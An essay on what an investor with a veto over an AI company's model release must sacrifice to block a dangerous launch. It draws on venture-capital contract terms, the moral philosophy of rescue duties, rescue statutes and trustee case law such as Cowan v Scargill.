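# How much an investor must give up to block a risky AI decision

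## What an investor can block and what blocking costs

Investors who put large sums into a young company usually get a say over some of its decisions as well as shares, and sometimes the power to block a decision. Suppose an investment fund owns part of a company building AI models, and their agreement bars the company from releasing a new model without the fund's consent. The company's testers call the latest model unsafe because it would help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computers. The chief executive still wants to release it next month because a rival is close behind, and she asks the fund to consent. Patients may come to harm if the fund agrees. If it refuses, it stands to lose money, the chief executive's goodwill and perhaps its place in the next round of funding, and the company may still find a way to release the model.

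The fund holds a *blocking right*, a legal power to stop a company's decision. Lawyers may call it a veto, a consent right or a protective provision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a decision. An investor with a blocking right can, so it is fair to ask how much it should be ready to lose before it lets a dangerous decision through.

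### Ways of blocking

Investors' blocking rights often sit in the company's charter as *protective provisions*, which list what the company may not do without the consent of its preferred stockholders. Investors usually buy preferred stock, which is repaid before the founders' and employees' common stock if the company is sold. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Weiss, notes that start-ups often base their charters on a template from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body of American venture investors. In the September 2023 version of that template, NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the list includes winding up or merging the company, rewriting its charter, issuing new shares of equal or higher rank, paying dividends, taking on debt and changing the size of the board.

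The list does not include releasing a product. The closest item is an optional clause on issuing digital tokens, which shows that investors can add a specific activity that worries them. They would have to do the same for model releases because, as the legal magazine Business Law Today explains, preferred stock carries special rights only where the parties have expressed them clearly. The fund in the example therefore negotiated an unusual right. A fund on standard terms would have to block something the release depends on, such as the share sale that pays for the computers.

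The holders of preferred stock act here, and they usually act together. According to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*, consent often takes more than half of the preferred shares, though a lead investor sometimes insists that the majority must include its own vote, which gives it a veto of its own. A smaller investor has to persuade others. Each of them may generally vote in its own economic interest, the NVCA template's drafters note, because a shareholder as such has no *fiduciary duty*, that is, no legal duty to manage power or money for someone else's benefit. (A fund may well have such a duty to its own clients.)

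A right to consent to restructuring works in much the same way, and again the investor itself decides. This right matters more for AI companies than for most, because some of them have built protections for the public into their legal form. An investor who holds it can refuse to let the company drop those protections. Microsoft had this kind of power over OpenAI's restructuring. Investors can also press a company to drop such protections. Weiss cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round of 2024 depended on the company changing its structure and removing a cap on investors' profits within two years.

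An investor who leads a large funding round usually gets a seat on the board, and under the NVCA template only the class of shareholders that elected a director can remove her without cause. The fund may choose the director and, if it controls enough of the class's votes, replace her. But it cannot order her to vote against a release, because she owes fiduciary duties to the company and all its stockholders. She needs reasons that concern the company. Weiss argues that directors may weigh safety whenever they can plausibly connect it to long-term shareholder value, so such reasons are often easy to find. Even then, she has one vote among several, unless the charter requires her approval.

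An investor that controls a laboratory's later funding needs no veto clause, because it can hold back the money. The cloud company that rents the laboratory its computers can likewise hold back computing power. Some investors pay in stages. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes a $10 million investment with $5 million paid at once and the rest only when the company reaches a milestone. But an investor that withholds a second payment it owes may lose its other powers, and so may be able to use this tactic only about once. The updated template for share purchases has optional language that converts such an investor's preferred stock into common stock, which ends its protective rights. NVCA's model investors' rights agreement (2025) has another optional clause, which ends an investor's right to join later rounds once it fails to buy its full share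 of one.

Vetoes can also conflict with staged payments. If a payment depends on launching a new version and the investor vetoes the launch, has the company missed its milestone? The law firm Foley & Lardner raises the general question of what happens when an investor's own controls prevent the company from meeting a milestone, and advises both sides to settle this beforehand.

### What blocking costs, and who pays

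Lost returns are the plainest cost. A blocked release brings in no revenue, and the investor's shares may fall in value.

The other losses are harder to count. A *strategic cost* is a loss other than immediate returns, such as a partnership, access to technology, influence or market position. Weiss writes that large technology companies that invest in AI start-ups typically care less about financial profit than about seeing new technology early, gaining access to talent, and finding markets for their own products. A damaged partnership may matter more to such an investor than anything that happens to its shares. Outsiders can hardly check this kind of loss, so it is easy to exaggerate.

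Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory which stops alone may lose years of progress and its place in the leading group, and that nobody would be safer for it. They do not measure this. The argument combines a claim about what is lost by blocking with a claim about whether blocking improves safety. An executive who wants an investor's signature has good reason to treat the two as one, but a ruinous block can still improve safety, and a block that loses little may not improve it at all.

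An investor can be held liable for how it uses a blocking right, though the risk is narrower than an investor might fear. The leading example is Basho Technologies, a software company that needed regular new funding. Georgetown, Chester Davenport's fund, owned a minority of Basho but could block it from selling new shares, which put the fund, in Davenport's words, "in the position of being the sole life line of the Company for money". Georgetown turned away or stalled a series of outside investors and delayed loan payments it owed to Basho. When Basho had nearly run out of money, Georgetown gave the board less than twenty hours to answer its own harsh offer, and the board accepted. *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* (Mundiya, Seidel and colleagues, 2018) reports that the judge ordered Davenport and the fund to pay $20.3 million. Davenport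 appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court and lost (*Davenport v. Basho Technologies HoldCo B, LLC*, 2019).

In the trial opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster starts from the rule that a shareholder owes the others no fiduciary duty. However small its stake, a shareholder that in fact controls a particular decision takes on that duty for that decision. He found that Georgetown had gained control through a combination of blocked offers, misinformation, threats and pressure on managers, and added that using its consent right alone would not have been enough. An investor that openly vetoes one dangerous release, and gains nothing from doing so, is acting very differently from Georgetown. If it then cuts off the company's cash until the company gives in, its conduct is probably closer to Georgetown's, even if its motives are good.

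A company can also *bypass* a block by replacing the blocker, buying it out, restructuring or moving the work elsewhere. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes a company whose board approved a $500 million sale of new shares that wiped out every protection of an earlier class of investors and removed their director. Those investors went to court afterwards. The NVCA template warns of mergers whose only business purpose is to escape the preferred holders' rights, and cites a 2019 case in which a Delaware court held that the protective provisions did not cover such a merger. Its list of acts that need consent now explicitly includes mergers and similar steps.

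A company can also go ahead without the consent it needs. The same drafters cite a 2010 case in which the court let stand a borrowing that breached an investor's consent right, because money would compensate the investor while undoing the deal might bankrupt the company. That may be fair to an ordinary investor, but damages are nearly worthless to one that blocked a decision to protect strangers, since the money goes to the fund and the hospital's patients are still hurt. The template offers optional wording that makes such an act void from the start. That can let a court cancel a share issue, but the court can't undo the release of a model, so the investor will have given something up for a consent right that didn't prevent the harm.

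These costs fall on several groups, and the person who decides may bear very little of them. Suppose that a veto lowers the company's value by $1 billion and the fund owns 5 per cent. The fund's stake falls by $50 million, and the other owners lose $950 million. If the fund's manager keeps a fifth of its profits, and the fund stays in profit either way, the manager gives up $10 million, or 1 per cent of the total loss, and the clients give up $40 million.

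It matters whether an investor gives up its own money or somebody else's. The other shareholders have a weaker complaint than the clients if the veto was already in the charter when they bought their shares. The clients' position depends on what they asked the manager to do and how much of their return the law lets a manager give up for other people's benefit.

### Duty, limit and blame

A *duty to prevent harm* is a moral duty to stop harm to others when one can. Its strength may depend on whether the person is a *contributor*, who helped create the danger, or a *bystander*, who did not but could stop it. A fund whose money paid to train the model is a contributor, at least to some degree. A fund that bought its shares last week from an earlier holder looks more like a bystander, because it put no money into the company, though it may hold the same veto.

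The duty also depends on the *expected harm*, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of injuring 10,000 people is an expected harm of 100 injuries. If a block has an even chance of holding, and would remove the danger completely if it held, it prevents 50 of those injuries on average. A block that only delays the decision by a month will often prevent fewer.

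The *cost limit* is the most that a duty to prevent harm can require someone to give up. It could rise with the expected harm, or be higher for someone who contributes to the harm than for a bystander. Philosophers disagree about how high it is, and some doubt that it exists. Those who argue for a low limit often rely on the *demandingness objection*, the claim that a moral principle is mistaken if it requires too much of those who follow it.

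An investor's "refusal" can mean refusing consent, which blocks the release, or refusing to block, which lets the release go ahead. Only the refusal to block needs a defence in what follows, and people can mean two things when they call that refusal "blameless".

An investor does nothing wrong by refusing to block a risky decision if the refusal is justified. Suppose the testers' warning concerns a flaw that might cost a few users small sums, and a veto would bankrupt a fund on which thousands of pensions depend. The fund may sign, because the loss from a veto would far outweigh the harm from the flaw.

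An *excused* refusal is wrong, but the person is not to blame for it. Now suppose the danger is grave and the fund could bear the loss, so it ought to veto. The partner who must decide has a seriously ill child, and her boss threatens to fire her that evening if she vetoes, which would end the child's health insurance. She signs, and though she should not have, few people would blame her.

If the fund was justified in not blocking, it has nothing to put right. If the partner was only excused, the fund still owes something to the people it failed to protect, a colleague under no such threat should still use the veto if there is time, and the superior is very much to blame. Excuses of this kind fit people better than institutions. A fund can plead ignorance if the company hid the test results, but it cannot be frightened or have a sick child to care for. When a fund says that blocking would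 have cost too much, it is nearly always claiming a justification, and it must show that the loss would have exceeded the limit.

The remaining question is how large a loss is enough to release the investor from the duty, given the harm, the chance that the block works and the investor's part in the danger.

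## The drowning child and Bob's Bugatti: what a person must give up to save others

Philosophers have argued for half a century about how much a person must give up to save others, mostly using invented emergencies. In the best known, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning, and nobody else is near. If he wades in, he will muddy his clothes and miss the start of a meeting. Almost everyone agrees that he must wade in.

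The philosopher Peter Singer published this case in a 1972 essay about famine, along with a strong and a weak version of a principle that would explain it. The strong version is that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* presents this version as the core of the essay. The weak version requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without giving up anything "morally significant".

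Both versions require the man to wade into the pond, but they differ on how large a loss he must accept. Under the strong version, he must accept any loss less bad than the child's death, so he could refuse little except his own death and perhaps some terrible injury. But Singer adds that a rescuer need not do anything wrong in itself, so a fund manager could object that a veto would break a promise to her clients. How much the weak version requires depends on what counts as morally significant, which Singer never defines. Barry and Øverland (2011), in *How Much for the Child?*, call the weak version his most obscure formulation. They point out that selling one's flat is plainly a significant loss, but it is hard to see why it would be *morally* significant if losing $100 is not.

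In 2009 Singer offered a third version, on which it is wrong not to prevent something bad if we can do it without "sacrificing anything nearly as important". Barry and Øverland argue that a person might still have to give up a hand. If we had to choose between saving one person's life and saving the hands of several others, we ought to save the life, so a single hand can't be nearly as important as a life. Singer asks far less of the public. He asks people who earn between $105,000 and $148,000 a year to give 5 per cent of their income, and those who earn more to give a rising share.

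We can't tell from the pond case which version is right, because the rescuer loses only a clean suit, and almost any principle would require so small a sacrifice. An investor who blocks a release may lose much more.

### Bob at the switch

The American philosopher Peter Unger described a more expensive rescue in his book *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), and Singer retold it in The New York Times in 1999. Bob is close to retirement and has put most of his savings into a rare old car, a Bugatti, that he cannot insure. He parks it by a railway siding and walks along the line. An empty runaway train is heading for a child on the track. Bob is too far away to warn the child, but he can throw a switch to send the train into the siding, where it will destroy his car. He thinks about his retirement and leaves the switch alone, and the train kills the child. Singer reports that audiences nearly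 always condemn Bob.

Bob resembles an investor more closely than the man at the pond does. He has put nearly all his wealth into one asset, and he stands to lose enough to change the rest of his life. Nobody has promised to repay him. He is also the only person at the switch, just as a fund may be the only investor with a veto.

Bob's situation differs from a fund's in three ways. Bob knows that the child will die and that the switch works, whereas a fund has to estimate the expected harm and the chance that someone will get around its block. None of the theories below requires a sacrifice that would save nobody, which matters for the case of OpenAI's board in November 2023. Bob also owns the car, while a fund mostly manages other people's money. Finally, Bob had nothing to do with the train, but the fund may have paid for the model.

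### A moderate limit

Barry and Øverland agree that Bob should throw the switch, but they deny that his case supports a high limit in general on what a person must give up to save others. They imagine Bob doing his banking at home when he overhears his neighbours, the Smiths, talking about their dying son, Jimmy. An expensive operation far away would cure Jimmy, but the family can't raise the money. Bob already has their account details, and one click would save Jimmy and use up most of Bob's retirement savings. He decides not to click. Barry and Øverland think he does nothing wrong, and they believe a great many people agree, even though in both cases a child will die unless Bob gives up most of his savings.

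Unger would probably have blamed bias. According to *If Oxfam ran the world* in the London Review of Books, he thinks self-serving irrationality marks our daily thinking about what we owe others. Barry and Øverland answer that the distortions Singer and Unger usually cite are missing here, because Jimmy is a particular child whom Bob can see and hear, the treatment will work, and Bob has good evidence that nobody else will pay.

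They propose a principle called Moderate: you ought to prevent something very bad from happening to another person if you can do so by making a sacrifice that is moderate compared with what that person stands to lose. They think a rescuer should give up a finger to save a child's life, unless perhaps the rescuer is a pianist, but need not give up a leg. To exclude other dangers, they describe a traveller at a deserted hospital where a surgeon can save a dying child only with a serum made from a human limb. Only the traveller could provide the limb, and they think he is allowed to refuse. They apply the same limit to money, because they think what ultimately matters is the loss of welfare, whatever form it takes.

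One of their explanations for why Bob can't keep his Bugatti is that he exposed his savings to *undue risk*. He put nearly everything he had into a single car that he could not insure, then drove it around and left it outside. Because of this carelessness, they suggest, he may have no right to protect his savings by letting a child die. The same answer could be given to a fund that has most of its money in one AI company and objects that a veto would ruin it. But the answer is not very convincing on its own, because it is hard to see why Bob's foolish investing should increase what he owes to a child who has nothing to do with it.

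Another difference between the two Bobs may matter more. Many people could pay for Jimmy's operation, but only one person is standing at the switch. Barry and Øverland set this aside because Singer and Unger think it irrelevant. That is fair in an argument against Singer and Unger, but other people may still think it matters. If being the only possible rescuer does raise the limit on what a person must give up, the limit is higher for a fund with the sole veto than for a fund with one of twenty votes.

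Their other answer, *cost sharing*, is that we may condemn Bob partly because we assume that society would, or should, make good his loss. Suppose that he can turn an avalanche away from a child only by sending it into the new house that holds his savings. Barry and Øverland think he must do this only if he can be reasonably sure that other people will compensate him. They also think that people who won't contribute shouldn't judge him harshly if he refuses. Suppose that a hundred people could compensate Bob and only one of them, Alice, is willing. If she offers only her fair share, a hundredth of the loss, she still can't blame him for refusing. To be able to blame him, she would have to offer to split the whole loss with him equally.

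Co-investors, customers or members of the public are in Alice's position if they think a fund should veto a release and the veto would make them safer. They can fairly ask the fund for only a moderate sacrifice unless they agree beforehand to share the loss, in which case they can ask it to risk more.

### Three ways to set the limit

Moderate leaves the size of the limit to ordinary judgement. Samuel Scheffler had earlier proposed something closer to a rule. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) he argued that people care about their own lives and projects far more than the importance of those projects to the world would warrant, and that a reasonable morality makes room for this. It gives each person permission to count his own losses more heavily than other people's. Put simply, a person must make a sacrifice only if

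benefit to others > *M* × cost to himself

where *M* is a number greater than 1. If *M* is 10, he may refuse any sacrifice that does not do others more than ten times as much good as it does him harm. The cost limit is therefore the benefit divided by *M*, and it doubles when the benefit doubles.

Scheffler did not give a value for *M*, so his verdict on Bob depends on the value chosen. Suppose that the child would have had sixty more good years, and that losing the car would make Bob's retirement worse by the equivalent of two. The benefit is thirty times the cost, so Bob must throw the switch if *M* is below 30. Suppose also that losing a leg is as bad as losing six good years. The traveller may then keep his leg only if *M* is at least 10. A value between 10 and 30 lets the traveller keep his leg and still requires Bob to throw the switch. But no value can require Bob to give up the car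 and also let him keep the money in his account, because the costs and benefits are the same in both stories. If both of these judgements about Bob are right, something besides cost and benefit affects the limit, such as his being the only one at the switch.

Liam Murphy instead objects that demanding principles make people who do their part cover for those who don't. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that a person who complies with a principle should never have to bear more than she would if everyone else complied too. This limit doesn't reduce what Bob must give up, because he is alone at the switch and would lose the car even if everyone else complied.

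If everyone connected with the unsafe model behaved as they should, the chief executive would hold it back without any veto. The fund would lose the income from the release anyway, so it can't call that loss an unfair burden. But rivals with equally dangerous models would hold theirs back too, and nobody would punish the fund for objecting. The lost market position and the damaged relationship are therefore extra costs that arise only because other people behave badly. On Murphy's view, the fund may refuse to block if these extra costs, which are mostly strategic, would leave it worse off than it would be if everyone behaved well.

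Barry and Øverland think that fairness among rescuers is irrelevant when someone needs rescuing. If two children are drowning and one of two passers-by walks off, the other has done her fair share once she pulls out one child, but it would be monstrous of her to leave the second in the water. The patients of a hospital could make a similar objection to a fund that blames a reckless rival for its own decision to sign.

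In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Garrett Cullity is concerned with moral demands that repeat. A person who has just given money to save a life can nearly always save another for about the same amount. An *iterative* test compares only the next sacrifice with the next life. Because each sacrifice looks small, a person who follows this test can end up giving away almost everything. An *aggregative* test also counts what the person has already given up.

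Cullity argues for a limit from the help that we owe each other in ordinary life, not simply from the size of the total. Stephanie Collins gives an example in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* (2020). If I can help you get back in touch with a long-lost friend without giving up much, I ought to. That would make no sense if it were wrong of you to spend time on friendship while others starve. So you may pursue the friendship, and by the same reasoning I may pursue similar things. A morality that left nobody free to have friends or projects would undermine many of the reasons we have for helping people.

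On this approach Bob should probably throw the switch once, since he can have a decent life without a Bugatti. If he saved up for another one and a new train came every year, at some point he could stop giving up his cars. An investor in AI may well face this kind of choice repeatedly, because laboratories release new models several times a year. If each veto costs a fund 2 per cent of its value, ten vetoes cost it about 18 per cent. A fund that has already used its veto nine times has a better claim to have done enough than one that has never used it.

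### What the demandingness objection can prove

Each of these limits favours the person who has to act. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks their defenders have not justified them. He notes in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that ordinary morality is already very demanding when it forbids people to harm others. If the only way to keep my house were to kill a stranger, I would have to lose the house. So a large sacrifice does not by itself cancel a duty. Anyone who thinks it cancels the duty to rescue must explain why allowing a death is so different from causing one, and Kagan doubts that anyone has done so.

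He had made a sharper version of the point against Scheffler in 1984. The formula compares what I lose with what others gain, regardless of how the harm comes about. If it lets me keep $10,000 that could save a stranger's life, it should also let me kill someone for $10,000. Almost nobody accepts that, so *M* can't be the same number in both cases. For outright harm, most people would put it below 1, since I may not break a stranger's arm even to save my own leg.

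David Sobel's *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007) describes Joe, who has two healthy kidneys, and Sally, who will die unless she gets one of them. A morality that requires Joe to give up a kidney seems to burden him heavily, but a morality that lets him keep both burdens Sally far more, because she dies. We call only the first morality demanding because we have already decided that the losses a morality requires matter more than the losses it allows. Sobel thinks this may be true, but the objection that a morality is too demanding depends on it and so can't prove it. When a fund complains that a duty to veto would cost it $50 million, the patients can reply that leaving it free to sign may harm them more.

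Both replies leave room for a limit, but it needs support from somewhere else, usually from the difference between harming people and failing to help them. Someone who fully accepts Kagan's argument can still judge Bob gently, because few of us would give up our own retirement savings for a stranger. That would excuse Bob's choice without justifying it, and excuses of this kind are much less useful to a fund.

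### When the investor paid for the danger

If the limit on what a person must give up rests on the difference between harming and failing to help, it protects bystanders best. Barry and Øverland make their rescuer a bystander who has never met the child and did not push or coax him into the pond. They write that if the rescuer had done either, it would be fairly uncontroversial that he must give up a great deal to save the child.

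*How Much for the Child?* does not argue for this claim, but its defence of Moderate supplies most of an argument. It suggests thinking of the limit as a contract among people who do not yet know who will need help and who will have to give it. They all want to be safe, and they also want to be free to follow their own plans. If the contract demanded too much of rescuers, people would keep away from accidents for fear of what they might have to give up, and more victims would die. But a heavy burden on contributors, who create the dangers, gives them a reason to create fewer. It also takes away less of their freedom than it would of a rescuer's, because they could have avoided it by not creating the danger.

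The same reasoning counts against basing an investor's duty on its veto alone. If investors with a veto had a duty to use it even when that would ruin them, sensible investors would stop asking for vetoes, and AI companies would face fewer checks. A duty based on having funded a dangerous system is harder to escape, because a fund can't avoid it by leaving the veto out of the contract.

An investor that only wrote a cheque may still have contributed to harm. In *Responding to Global Poverty* (2016), Barry and Øverland count enabling as one way of contributing. A country that sells weapons to a regime that uses them to terrorise its own population has contributed to the terror, even though others do the shooting, and its contribution is particularly bad if it knew what it was providing. The fund in the opening example is similarly removed from the harm. It paid to train the model, but a criminal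 would still have to break into the hospital's computers.

It also matters what the fund knew. If nobody could tell what the model would be able to do when the fund invested, as may be the case, its payment was hardly like an arms sale. But by the time the chief executive asks for the fund's consent, the testers have reported. If the release can't go ahead without the fund's signature, a fund that signs helps to cause the harm, and does so knowing the danger. This is true even of a fund that bought its shares last week, so that fund is less of a bystander than it first appeared. If the contract instead lets the release proceed unless the fund objects within ten days, a fund that does nothing seems merely to allow the harm. It would be odd if the fund's obligation depended so much on how a lawyer drafted the clause. Whether the fund paid for the model seems a sounder basis for deciding how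 much it must bear.

Suppose that the danger to the child is Bob's car instead of a train. He parked it carelessly on a hill, it is rolling towards the child, and he can stop it only by wrecking it. He would lose as much of his savings as in the original case, but hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse for letting the car hit the child. The fund that paid for the model is closer to this Bob than to the one who happened to be walking along the railway line, though its share in the danger is smaller than his and other people's choices come between its investment and any harm. Cullity's point about repeated demands also helps a contributor less, since a driver who has braked for nine pedestrians must still brake for the tenth.

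None of this gives a figure for how much the fund must give up. Barry and Øverland say only that the cost a contributor must bear would be "quite high". In Scheffler's formula, the fund's *M* should be lower than a bystander's, and lower still if it knew of the danger when it paid.

### Whether a fund can be overburdened

Scheffler's permission exists because people have lives to lead, which a fund does not. A fund has no friends, and vetoing a release will not leave it poor in old age. So it may have no right at all to object that a veto demands too much of it.

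Collins argues that there is no limit on how much an organisation can be morally required to give up. She means organisations with a settled way of making decisions, whose decisions can differ from what any member would choose, and she thinks they can have moral duties of their own. Most of us feel that some duties would be too demanding for them. Singer himself has said that art galleries need not give their takings to the poor, and it seems harsh to expect a small family petrol station to convert to clean energy and go out of business. Collins looks for a theory that would justify these feelings and does not find one.

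Collins argues that a duty can be too much for an organisation's members without being too much for the organisation. Her example is a charity whose only aim is justice. It might work its staff to exhaustion, which would be terrible for them, but the charity would only be getting more of what it exists to achieve. Because the staff suffer as private people, she counts their exhaustion as a burden on third parties. She thinks this burden may well cancel the charity's duty, though not because the duty is too much for the charity.

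Organisations might also have deep aims that deserve protection, as a person's projects do. Collins was once more sympathetic to this idea. In *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations*, she and Holly Lawford-Smith argued that groups and individuals are on a par in the obligations they can have and in how much those obligations weigh. In her later paper, she tests the familiar defences of a limit on what one must give up. Cullity's depends on our owing each other help with our projects, but we don't think we owe an oil company help in finding oil. Murphy's depends on fairness, but treating all oil companies fairly might require every one of them to change its business. Scheffler's depends on a personal point of view. Collins argues that an organisation's aims are less fully its own than a person's are, because outsiders design its way of forming aims and impose it at the founding, which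 nobody can do to a child. Her argument does not depend on the fact that organisations have no feelings.

That last step is the weakest, since parents and schools do much to shape children, and some organisations repeatedly rewrite their own rules. But even if one rejects it, a fund's aim of earning a high return does not seem to need protecting for its own sake. It matters because of the people who will get the money.

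On Collins's account, the only excuse left to an organisation is that it is unable to act. A basketball team can't turn itself into a knitting circle overnight, because its members would first have to agree to change what the team is for. But given time, most organisations can change almost anything. Collins suggests that ExxonMobil may be unable to stop selling oil this month but, if its basic purpose is to supply energy, could move to clean sources over the years. She concludes that we can ask "an awful lot" of organisations. This excuse is little help to a fund. It may be unable to rewrite its agreement with its clients before next month's release, but where it already has the right to withhold consent, it need only leave a form unsigned.

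The natural reply is that a fund's beneficiaries, such as teachers saving for retirement, do have lives to lead and would bear the loss. Collins discusses an organisation's members rather than its beneficiaries, but her treatment of third parties fits beneficiaries well. Their losses count, and may even cancel the duty, but the fund can't count those losses as its own.

This affects how heavily the losses count. Scheffler's *M* permits people to favour themselves. A teacher who held his shares directly could use that permission, and it would be strange if he lost it by hiring someone to look after his money. I suggest that in most cases the manager may claim for each client what that client could claim for himself, and no more. She then need not weigh the teacher and the hospital patient equally, even though she is not favouring herself when she decides what to do with the teacher's savings.

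Those claims are often small. Suppose a veto costs a fund's clients $40 million. If 200,000 savers share the loss, each loses $200, an amount that Moderate would require any of them to pay to prevent a grave injury. If the clients are 400 workers with no other pension, each loses $100,000, and the fund has a serious case for refusing to veto. Brian Berkey, whose work Collins discusses, holds that individual members' complaints will never match the good a large organisation can do. Collins replies that this assumes the limit on what a person must give up rises with the benefit, as Scheffler's does. If instead no one can be required to fall below a fixed floor, the 400 workers could invoke that floor however many patients were at risk.

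### Cost limits in rescue law

Some legislatures have had to specify how much a rescuer must give up, but American courts mostly avoided the problem by recognising no general duty to rescue. *Duty to Aid the Endangered Act* (1982), an article in the Vermont Law Review, collects the resulting decisions. A doctor could turn away a violently ill patient when no other doctor was available, and a man who rented out a canoe was not liable for refusing to help when his customer capsized. One reason for the rule was that judges doubted that they or a jury could weigh the victim's danger against the rescuer's risk. The courts did make some exceptions. For example, people whose own negligence had injured someone had to come to that person's aid, which resembles Barry and Øverland's view of contributors.

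Vermont broke with the rule in 1968. *Emergency medical care* (Vermont Statutes Online, 1968) requires anyone who knows that another person is exposed to grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, unless others are already giving it. The duty does not apply if helping would bring "danger or peril" to the rescuer or interfere with "important duties owed to others". A person who wilfully breaks the law faces a fine of up to $100. The statute does not mention financial loss, though a court could perhaps consider it when deciding what assistance is reasonable.

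Section 323c of the German criminal code is stronger and sets a more open-ended limit on the duty to help. In the English translation from juris, the German legal database, it punishes anyone who fails to help in an accident, common danger or emergency when help is necessary and "can reasonably be expected under the circumstances". Help can be expected especially where the person could have given it without substantial danger to himself and without breaching other important duties. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison. Danger and conflicting duties are only the leading examples, so a heavy financial loss could also make it unreasonable to expect help.

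Courts do apply the section, but to rescues that require little of the rescuer. Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue* reports fines of 2,400 to 3,600 euros for bank customers who walked past an elderly man collapsed in the lobby. A phone call would have been enough, so the case is little help in judging whether Bob must sacrifice his Bugatti.

Swiss law comes closer to separating contributors from bystanders. Article 128 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) requires a person to help anyone he has injured, but to help a stranger only if the stranger is in immediate danger of death. In both cases, he must do only what one could reasonably expect of him. The person who caused the injury therefore has a duty in more situations, though the article does not expressly make him bear a greater burden in any one of them.

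Lawmakers wrote these statutes for accidents, and the statutes are unlikely to cover an investor who approves a risky AI model. Their limits are still useful here, because both Vermont and Germany excuse a person from a rescue that would conflict with an important duty to someone else. A nurse, for example, may stay with her patient when she hears a crash outside. A fund manager might cite her duty to her clients in the same way, but a duty to earn them a good return is harder to call important when strangers may be badly hurt. That duty excuses her only to the extent that the law forbids her to give up some of the return.

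## Trustees and directors: how much of other people's return the law lets them give up

A fund manager urged to block a dangerous AI release may well reply that the money is not hers to lose. Judges usually hear this argument made against a *trustee*, a person who holds property for the benefit of others, by savers or regulators who complain that the trustee put a good cause ahead of savers' returns. How much return a trustee may give up depends on whose money it is and what they meant it for.

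### A union blocks a pension fund's plan

In the best-known English case, *Cowan v Scargill*, the National Union of Mineworkers had appointed five of the miners' pension scheme's trustees, half the total. They refused to approve an investment plan unless it ruled out overseas companies and the oil and gas industry, which competed with coal. Arthur Scargill, the union's leader, represented himself in court and argued that such investments would damage the coal industry, and that he could keep objecting to them even if doing so lost the fund money.

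In a judgment reported in 1985, Sir Robert Megarry decided that the union's trustees had breached their duties. Trustees must put their beneficiaries first, and where a trust exists to provide money, the beneficiaries' best interests are normally their best financial interests. Many of the scheme's beneficiaries were retired miners, or the widows and children of miners who had died. Megarry thought their connection to the coal industry's fortunes was too remote to justify the block.

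Megarry allowed two exceptions. If an investment chosen on social or political grounds does as well for the beneficiaries as the alternative, it is hard in practice to criticise the trustees for choosing it. And if all the beneficiaries were adults with strict moral views, they might prefer a smaller pension to a larger one earned from a trade they considered evil. He expected the second case to be very rare. Green (2022), in *Butler-Sloss and ors v Charity Commission for England and Wales and anor*, reads that exception as depending heavily on the beneficiaries' consent.

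Lawyers have argued about the case ever since. In 2005, the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer called it an unreliable authority, partly because Scargill had no lawyer. Megarry himself said in a lecture after the case that nobody should read it as requiring profit at all costs. But even on a narrow reading, trustees can't use other people's pensions to help an industry or a cause of their own.

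A trustee's sense of honour is not enough to justify giving up beneficiaries' money. In *Buttle v Saunders* (1950), trustees selling a property turned down a late, higher offer because they felt bound in honour to the first buyer. The court held that they were wrong to consider only that. Critics of the decision point out that a large pension fund would lose money if it became known for dishonourable dealing. A trustee investing in AI could make the same argument about a reputation for approving dangerous releases. That might justify her refusal to approve one, even though her conscience alone would not.

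It also matters how trustees reach their decision. Edinburgh's council sold its trust funds' South African investments during apartheid. In *Martin v City of Edinburgh District Council* (1988), a Scottish court held that the council had breached its duty as a trustee because it had applied its own anti-apartheid policy without taking professional advice or considering whether the sale was in the beneficiaries' interests. The court did not say that selling was necessarily wrong. A pension fund that adopted a rule of vetoing every release its testers disliked, without considering the consequences for its members, would be open to the same complaint.

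### What counts as a significant loss

In *Harries v Church Commissioners* (1992), the Bishop of Oxford and other clergy challenged the investment policy of the Church Commissioners, who manage much of the Church of England's money. The Commissioners already refused to invest in businesses such as arms and tobacco, which excluded about 13 per cent of listed British companies by value. The bishop wanted a stricter policy, particularly on South Africa, that would have excluded about 37 per cent.

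Sir Donald Nicholls accepted the existing policy and refused to order a stricter one. The Commissioners' charitable purpose was to support the clergy financially, and he thought they were right not to prefer one disputed view of Christian ethics over another when doing so risked "significant financial detriment". Hansard (1999) records a later parliamentary answer that the Commissioners were excluding about 10 per cent of the British stock market.

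These percentages measure how much of the market a fund can't buy, not how much return it may give up. A fund that can't buy 13 per cent of the market may lose nothing, because it can buy other shares with similar prospects. An investor that vetoes a release reduces the value of shares it already owns, and can't avoid that loss by buying others. Under English law, however, the loss is compared with the whole fund, so a loss on one holding may still be small.

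In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, turned the case law into a test for pension trustees. Its *Fiduciary duties of investment intermediaries* begins with risks that could affect the fund's return, which trustees should take into account whether or not they are also ethical concerns. If an attack on a hospital would expose the AI company to ruinous lawsuits, a trustee can oppose the release for the members' financial benefit.

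Trustees may act on a non-financial concern only if they have good reason to think that the members share it and there is no risk of significant financial detriment to the fund. The first condition might be easier to meet for a dangerous AI model than it was for Scargill's campaign against oil. People disagree about coal and Christian ethics, but few pension savers want their money to help anyone break into a hospital's computers. Members may still disagree about whether the testers are right, so a trustee who wants to rely on their support would do well to consult them before the chief executive asks for a decision.

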